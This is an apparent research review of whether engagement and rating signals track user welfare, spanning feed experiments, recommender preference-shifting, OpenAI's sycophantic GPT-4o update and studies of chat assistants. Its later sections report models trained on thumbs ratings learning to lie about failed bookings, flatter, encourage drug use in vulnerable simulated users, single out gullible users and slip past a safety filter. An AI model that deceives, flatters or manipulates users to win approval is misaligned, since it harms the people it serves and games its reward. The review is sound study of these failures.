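Before launch, a company can estimate p by asking test users how many items they wanted to see. If they wanted two and watched five, the three extra items give p/(1 − p) = 3, so p is 0.75. The company can also insert a pause, and if many people leave as soon as the pause appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Return visits can provide further evidence.

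The model optimistically assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates p, or opens the app out of habit, may keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

### Consequences that arrive after the rating

Ratings can also mislead when the user has no inner conflict but gives her verdict too early. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between foresight value, which is what a person expects to gain at the end of a conversation, and hindsight value, which reflects what happens afterwards. In simplified form,

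rating now = actual outcome + error in the user's forecast

If the error in a user's forecast has nothing to do with the answer, it only adds noise, which averages out over many ratings. But the assistant's answer influences the forecast, so training on immediate ratings rewards answers that raise the user's expectations, whether or not those expectations are justified.

One example is a shopper who wants an 8K television when none of the three on sale has that resolution. If the assistant is honest, she buys nothing, which scores 0. If it falsely says one of them is 8K, she may expect to get what she wanted and give a high rating. She then buys a television that doesn't meet her requirement, which scores −1. In simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the shoppers' actual results below zero.

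Showing people the outcome before they rate removes the reward for raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that this works even if a model simulates the outcome imperfectly, provided that the assistant's claims do not influence the simulation. An assistant that falsely told a shopper a television was 8K would then gain nothing, because the claim would not improve the simulated result. The assistant could still learn the simulation's errors.

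Immediate ratings remain a sound target when the user can check the result at once or when the answer hardly affects her expectations.

Later ratings don't capture effects that the user never sees. The diner in Uğurel and Yabe's example can notice the traffic on the way to a restaurant, but she can't observe the meal she would have had at the nearby café. Uğurel and Yabe propose two rules for deciding whether to recommend a place. The first requires a high enough probability that the benefit will exceed the cost of getting there. If the expected benefit is 5, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2, and the trip costs 4, that probability is 69%. A system that requires 80% would suggest somewhere closer or make no recommendation. The second rule limits how much worse the recommendation is likely to be than the best available alternative. Both rules require estimates of costs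 that clicks and visits don't reveal, and Uğurel and Yabe have tested them only in simulation.

### Changing what the user wants

A recommender can also raise its score by changing the user's tastes, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content is available or because people who hold them behave more predictably. A system trained to maximize engagement over a long period scores higher by moving users towards those tastes, even if nobody designed it to do so.

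Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simple example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. Over n steps, influencing him scores

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

while leaving him alone scores 0. Influence therefore pays if the system plans more than two steps ahead.

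The 2022 paper tests the idea with simulated users whose tastes change with what they see. The researchers compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that maximized engagement over time. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for content that users would have valued less under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

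| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would rate the long-term recommender best, but the recommender's choices had almost no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty worked well, partly because it used the same standards as the final evaluation. The researchers also designed the simulation so that influencing users would be rewarded, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is on real platforms.

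Pre-launch tests can miss this effect if they underestimate how easily tastes change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose taste moves towards whatever she has already seen, and a test that assumed too little movement. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with scores in simulated use. The version with the highest test score got 61,099 in the test but 986 in use, while the best version in use got 56,539. As with the ten extreme posts, a strong overall correlation was a poor guide to the version the designer would choose.

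Optimizing engagement is safer when users' tastes can't change much over the period the system plans for, or when users would approve of the change both before and after. Planning over shorter periods can help, but in the 2022 simulation even the short-term recommender shifted people's tastes. If everything is instead judged by the user's original tastes, a therapy chatbot trained on what a client approves of today could reinforce the unhealthy thoughts he came to overcome. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which tastes should count, and found that each either permitted unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

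### The charge of paternalism

All these models allow for choices that leave the user worse off. A critic can object that calling such choices mistakes is paternalistic, because it replaces the user's judgement with the designer's. If Ana spends an evening watching cookery videos, perhaps that is how she wanted to spend it.

The objection is strong when the designer decides what counts as harmful pull. In the first model, a c of 0.5 and a pull variance of 4 gave a slope of −0.2. But people may enjoy pull for its own sake, as they do the suspense of a thriller. If c is −0.5 and the variance is unchanged, the slope becomes 0.6, and the designer would be wrong to discard the signal. The best reply is to estimate c from users' judgements, for example by asking a random sample whether they were glad they had watched.

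Judging a signal by its delayed effects is less open to the charge of imposing an outside standard, because the shopper herself asked for an 8K television and didn't get one. Hindsight is still imperfect, since people sometimes regret a sensible decision that turned out badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, which is open to challenge. Someone who says she wants more news and fewer comedies may be describing what she thinks she ought to want. In response, a designer can point to what people do when they can limit their own use. If more users choose to add break reminders while a platform is optimizing for engagement, the researchers take this as evidence that the platform is working against its users. Reminders that users turn on for themselves also impose nothing on anyone else. But users who leave them off may be satisfied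 or may not know the reminders exist.

Another reply is that a feed has to put something first, and ranking by clicks also involves a judgement about which preferences count, because it favours what people want in the moment over what they want on reflection. That is true, but it doesn't justify every alternative. Uğurel and Yabe's option of making no recommendation is less intrusive than choosing a supposedly better restaurant for the diner, because she can still decide for herself.

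The objection is hardest to answer when preferences change. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. Whichever request it follows, it overrides the other. The researchers note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome, such as introducing Bob to a sport he hates at first and comes to love. A formula can't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence without a judgement about the change itself.

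The assistant could remind Alice of her earlier request and then place the order if she confirms. That seems a reasonable compromise if she changed her mind on her own. But her confirmation is much weaker evidence of what she wants if the assistant has spent weeks soothing her health worries because that raised her satisfaction.

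## Testing the signals against welfare on feeds and video platforms

Models show how engagement could diverge from welfare, but we need experiments to find out whether it does on a real platform, and by how much. A good test randomly assigns people to different rankings or levels of use, because heavy users differ from light users in many other ways. It also measures something besides engagement, such as satisfaction, mood or the amount of use people would choose in advance.

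Experiments that change how much people use a platform don't isolate the effect of its ranking. If someone feels better after six weeks away from Facebook, the cause could be a break from the ranking, the adverts or friends' holiday photographs. To measure the effect of the ranking, an experiment has to change the ranking and keep everything else the same.

Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies. If the outcome is normally distributed, an effect of 0.5 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 69th, while an effect of 0.05 SD moves her to the 52nd.

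### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those the same people would have seen in a chronological feed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed.

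Users then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post made them feel about each side. The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones.

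| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about her own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
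| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomized tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users preferred the ranked posts by only 0.06 SD overall, a small gain for a system that predicts each user's interests, when the alternative just puts the newest post first. They wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, so engagement and stated preference conflicted for political content.

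After reading the ranked posts, people reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the posts to leave them happier and less angry, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring users back.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than the engagement-based timeline. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing posts by the user's opponents, including their attacks on her side. Attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the timeline became far less hostile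 and did not have more posts from the user's own side.

Each participant judged one snapshot of their feed, post by post, so the audit can't show the effects of months of exposure. The simulated feed had only twenty posts to draw on, half of them already selected for engagement. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Some of the pattern may be specific to Twitter. In the audit's 2023 preprint, the most amplified account belonged to Elon Musk, the platform's owner. It appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked timelines than in the chronological ones, while Reuters appeared 518 fewer times.

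### Replies, comments and Facebook's 2018 change

Later data from the same platform suggest which signal may be responsible. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

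The researchers then compared users' values with the posts they had reacted to.

| Reaction | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts were reasonable evidence of what people said they valued. Replies were close to useless as evidence, though the 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, replied to posts they objected to and so were shown more of them. This is plausible, but there is little data on replies. The analysis used 961 reactions from 149 people, and if the paper's figure of 6.8% for replies applies to that set, only about 65 were replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the explanation.

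In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. It presented the change as a move away from raw engagement, and Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. But Facebook faced a similar problem with comments, which can be angry, as replies can.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The company allegedly shut that research down. Facebook disputed the newspaper's account and pointed to its other work against polarization. The warning is good evidence of what some employees believed about the algorithms in general, but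 it does not measure how the new ranking weights affected users. That would require a comparison with people who kept the old ranking.

Rathje and colleagues found that social media users are much more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect is stronger than that of emotional language. A feed that rewards sharing would therefore tend to promote such posts. But their data can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow, which is why the Twitter audit used a chronological feed as its baseline.

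### Use that people would rather avoid

Stated preferences about single posts are weak evidence of whether people want to spend two hours a day on a feed. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define a self-control problem as using these apps more today than one would have chosen in advance. This is close to the conflict between the impulsive and reflective selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

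The researchers assigned two treatments at random. One let people set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits.

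The other treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

The paper's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, combines the two results. If a person cuts her use today, her weaker habit reduces her use tomorrow as well, so a lasting limit has a larger effect than the first cut. A rough calculation shows how much larger. Each minute cut in one three-week period was followed by a cut of 19/56 = 0.34 minutes in the next period, and the effect then shrank by a factor of 12/19 = 0.63. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the total is

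1 + 0.34 / (1 − 0.63) = 1.9 minutes

and 22 minutes becomes about 42. The researchers' full model gives 48 minutes, which is 31% of the use people started with. In a 2026 policy brief they round this to about a third.

The 16% was therefore measured, whereas the 31% depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The estimate also assumes that the limits removed people's self-control problems completely, which probably makes it too low. Other features of the study may make it too high. The surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have a smaller effect. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, among people who had chosen to take part.

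Even if 31% of the time people spent on these apps was excess, they would have chosen most of their use in advance. A company that counts minutes as value therefore overstates that value substantially, but the minutes are still worth something. The experiment also does not show that ranking caused the excess, because it did not change anyone's feed.

People who were paid to use the apps less scored higher on an index of wellbeing, with significant gains in concentration and avoiding distraction. Changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not significant.

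### Leaving the platform altogether

A larger pair of experiments measured mood directly. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues had some users deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while a comparison group deactivated for only the first week. About 36,000 people took part, according to NDTV.

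Six weeks without Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and six weeks without Instagram improved them by 0.041 SD. The researchers translate this as about 3.8% more people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" (Business Today, 2026). The Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested (Reason, 2025). In exploratory results, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, so the averages may hide larger effects in some groups.

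Even these small effects seem uncertain. People knew they had left the platform, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. According to Northeastern University's summary, more people dropped out of one group than the other, and the results might differ outside an election. People also spent much of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiments compared Facebook with a mix of activities that included rival feeds. They provide weaker evidence about what would happen if people put their phones away.

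Earlier work supports the direction of the result. A 2019 study of 2,844 people by researchers at Stanford and New York University found that a month without Facebook improved happiness. Most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot experiments with 894 people in three countries and a planned global experiment, which should show whether the effect holds elsewhere.

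### What personalized ranking is worth

The strongest evidence that personalization benefits users comes from shopping. Economists measure the benefit as consumer surplus, the value of a purchase to the buyer minus what she pays. Suppose a shop's bestseller list leads Ana to a £60 lamp worth £65 to her, while a personalized list leads her to another £60 lamp worth £80 to her. Her surplus rises from £5 to £20. Donnelly and colleagues (2024) estimated such gains in a large field experiment. According to Uğurel and Yabe's summary of the study, personalized rankings produced substantial gains over a single bestseller list for everyone, though some customers gained much more than others.

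Shopping is a favourable case for this method because buyers are more careful when spending money and can often return what they don't like. But an estimate based on purchases still counts an impulsive or misinformed choice as a gain. Free feeds also have no prices, so analysts need another way to value what people see.

Netflix falls in between, because subscribers pay a monthly fee and then watch as much as they like. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modeled viewing from the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles, then used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

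| Replacement | Predicted change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of personalized method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Netflix did not make these changes, but the researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed people more or fewer titles from certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what happened.

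The researchers also examined why people who are recommended a title on Netflix are more likely to watch it than average users who are not. About 51% of the gap arose because the recommender picks people who would probably have watched anyway. Another 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The remaining 42% arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the people Netflix chose to show them to, which counts against the idea that the recommender merely pushes titles at people. Titles that appeal strongly to a sizeable minority gained the most.

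Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, yet they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They argue that higher retention should reflect some benefit to viewers, but that the size of the benefit depends on why people watch more. A viewer who finds a good film in two minutes instead of twenty is better off, but one who starts another series at midnight because it appeared on the screen may not be. The researchers' model treats both cases as a "bonus" that makes a recommended title more attractive.

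For social media, even asking people directly gives conflicting valuations. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up. If Ana would pay £2 a month for an app but want £20 to leave it, an economist could use either figure as the app's value to her. Sunstein concludes that many people use social media because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. If so, part of the £20 compensates Ana for being the only one of her friends to leave. The deactivation experiments have the same limitation, since most of the participants' friends stayed on the platform.

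### Switching the ranking off

Replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed made little difference in the largest tests, though it might be expected to help if the ranking does serious harm. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They detected no change in polarization or political attitudes, although those users engaged less and saw quite different political content (recounted in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

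Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They paid 4,965 users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
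|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Political views | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |
| Subjective wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

The accounts people follow may explain the difference between the columns. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and they would still see those accounts if they later went back to chronological order. A chronological feed after years of ranking therefore differs from the one a person would have had without ranking. This makes the null results from Meta weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on attitudes. It also affects the Twitter audit, whose chronological baseline already contained accounts that users may have found through ranking.

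A shift in political views is not in itself a gain or loss in a user's welfare, so the wellbeing result is more relevant here. Switching the ranking on increased people's use of X but had no detectable effect on their wellbeing, so the result gives little support to either side of the argument.

### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed what it promotes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* later published, describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Americans. A browser extension reordered people's feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that showed several signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them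 for others.

Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, users also reported 5 points less anger and nearly 4 points less sadness, on scales of 0 to 100, when the ranking moved those posts down. By the end of the experiment, however, the emotions users associated with their past week on social media did not differ significantly.

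Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect is probably small, but their figures don't rule out a commercially important one. Among users who saw fewer hostile posts, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These rates are 38% and 16% lower, and the study may have had too few people to distinguish the differences from chance.

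Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who used those sites on a computer. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.

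On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the same 100-point scale. This result was significant at the usual 5% level, but it needs some caution because the study had ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The similar effect in the earlier experiment makes it more credible.

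Daily time on the site fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The increase on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not maximizing use. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. Still, a ranking that is better for society may be a little less pleasant to use, so a company that adopts one should measure both its social effects and users' experiences.

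Both experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve, because they left phone apps unchanged and gave the people who write posts no reason to write differently. Two other recent studies had similar results. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested an alternative ranking on Bluesky, a smaller social network, and found that it gave users a more accurate view of social norms without reducing their enjoyment. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which alternatives to engagement ranking improved people's beliefs.

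### Where engagement and welfare part

How far engagement diverges from users' interests depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Divergence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with posts | Shown for political posts on Twitter, but not for posts overall | Whether people would still prefer a feed ranked by stated preference after months of use |
| Regret about use | Substantial, if judged by the limits people set for themselves | How much of the unwanted use is due to ranking |
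| Mood | Small gains from leaving Facebook, less certain for Instagram; reranking changes anger during use | Effects that last, and effects when whole groups of friends cut back |
| Polarization | Small reductions from demoting hostile posts, none detected from chronological feeds | What happens when a platform changes the ranking for everyone |
| Time use | Better rankings cost little time on Facebook and Reddit, and added some on X | The same changes on phones |

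Short-video apps are the largest gap in this evidence. Audits and reranking experiments have mostly used sites with written posts, which researchers can reach through a browser extension. The experiment with celebrity bedtime reminders measured viewing but not sleep or wellbeing.

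## Testing the signals against welfare in chat assistants

The evidence on chat assistants comes from a product update that went wrong, a large set of rated conversations, training runs with simulated users, and short experiments that recorded both what people thought of an assistant and how using it affected them. Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people have written, an assistant writes its own answers, so training can push it towards whatever wording users approve of.

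### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the tests.

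OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory, which carries information over from earlier conversations. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

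OpenAI blames the combination of changes rather than the thumbs ratings alone. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. An invented example shows how changes can cause a problem only in combination. Suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.10, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.04 towards flattery. The frank answer still wins by 0.06 with any one change, but the flattering answer wins by 0.02 with all three.

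Before the release, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The model had just been trained on one of these interaction signals. If that training had taught it to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

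Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users in the trial liked the model. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that return rates had become an important measure of success by then. Engineers had made many versions of the update. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company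 watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rates are better evidence of usefulness for a calculator or a map than for an assistant, because people may also come back to an assistant for its praise, and the rate alone doesn't show why they returned.

OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. They also report a simpler cause, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation if the thumbs reward was the largest of several causes. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change left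 out at a time, which would show how much each change contributed. The episode is strong evidence that thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and return rates can all favour a model that its developer withdraws three days later, but much weaker evidence of what training on thumbs ratings does by itself.

We also don't know what most users thought of the update. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are self-selected, like people who click a thumbs button. Perhaps flattery pleases people in a single answer but annoys them after twenty, in which case a longer trial would have caught the problem. Or perhaps most users kept liking it, and OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged flattery was bad for them. No published figure distinguishes between these explanations.

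Another weakness of the A/B test was that it compared the new model only with the one already in use. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March. Soon after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version. If each release flatters users slightly more than the one before, no single test will show the total increase.

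Average ratings are also a poor measure of rare harms. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT contributes to a crisis, or whether these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 people on each version, that would be 7 people per version. If a new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be mistaken for chance. The 7 extra people would hardly affect the average rating even if all of them were unhappy, and some might give a thumbs-up.

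In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users called it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so its safer behaviour may not be the reason people liked it less. Still, a company that judged the models only by how much users liked them might have kept the one that was worse at detecting mental health problems.

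### Ratings of conversations that could mislead the user

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, offers more direct evidence than the GPT-4o episode of how ordinary users rate answers that may harm them. The researchers had a language model judge more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, for whether each could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's theory that her colleagues are spying on her could distort her beliefs. One that writes all of her messages to her boyfriend could lead her to act in ways that do not reflect her own values.

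The language model graded the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs of actual distortion. The table compares the share of positive ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
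| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The right-hand column partly follows from how the researchers identified these cases. They counted regret among the signs of distorted action, as when a user sent a message the assistant had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". A user who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of distorted belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already close to praise. The column is best read as evidence that ratings depend on what users have noticed by the time they rate.

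Regret often comes too late to be recorded. Suppose Ana asks an assistant for a blunt message to her sister, gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it. If her sister stops speaking to her, Ana may never go back to the conversation to say so. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they expect their counts of actual distortion to be too low.

The middle column is more informative, but it doesn't show that users prefer misleading answers to better ones. Users chose whether to rate, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Suppose users who ask for reassurance approve of 80% of the reassuring answers they get, compared with an average of 70% across all conversations. The same users might have approved of 85% of answers that gently questioned them. The reassuring answers would then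 be rated above average because of who was asking, and training on a comparison of both kinds of answer among these users would reduce the reassurance.

The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be explained just by people who discuss relationships rating more generously than people who write code. People who discuss the same subject could still differ in how they rate. A developer could test for this by randomly giving users who ask for reassurance one of two kinds of answer and comparing the ratings.

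The grading is imprecise too. In tests, more than 95% of the language model's grades fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, which decides whether the conversation counts. Such errors would usually make the two groups look more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden a difference in ratings than to have created one.

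Serious cases are rare but concentrated in certain subjects. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that tracks one approval rate for the whole product is therefore largely measuring how well its assistant writes code, and could miss a change in its relationship advice.

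In many of these conversations, users got what they asked for. When beliefs were at stake, users most commonly looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. A thumbs-up in such a case is probably accurate evidence of what the user wanted at that moment. The researchers suggest that it may even reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement. Ratings can't establish whether users would endorse the exchange on reflection, so researchers would have to ask them later.

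The same researchers also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude encourages such answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into them, for instance by having the user ask it to settle a moral question for her. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of them. If the reward model had favoured the worrying answers, their share of the picks would have risen as the groups grew. The share barely changed in either direction. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result is mildly reassuring about that approach. It also means that further training would not remove the problem. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings could give quite different results.

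### Training on simulated ratings

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had trained models with thumbs ratings as the only reward. As described earlier, the models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use in simulated users who wanted encouragement. They also learned to endorse any political opinion the user seemed to hold, however extreme. In another test, simulated users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.

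The most worrying result was that the model singled out the users who rewarded harmful advice, even when they made up only 2% of users. The researchers had given each user in the therapy conversations a short background, which implied that the 2% were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. The trained model gave different advice even to two users whose messages were nearly identical except for these traits. In further tests, traits that didn't mention gullibility also worked, so any detail that correlated with generous ratings could serve as the cue.

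Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. The researchers first added standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, but its scores on standard safety tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking test, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this behaviour, which would also be harder for a developer to spot than lying.

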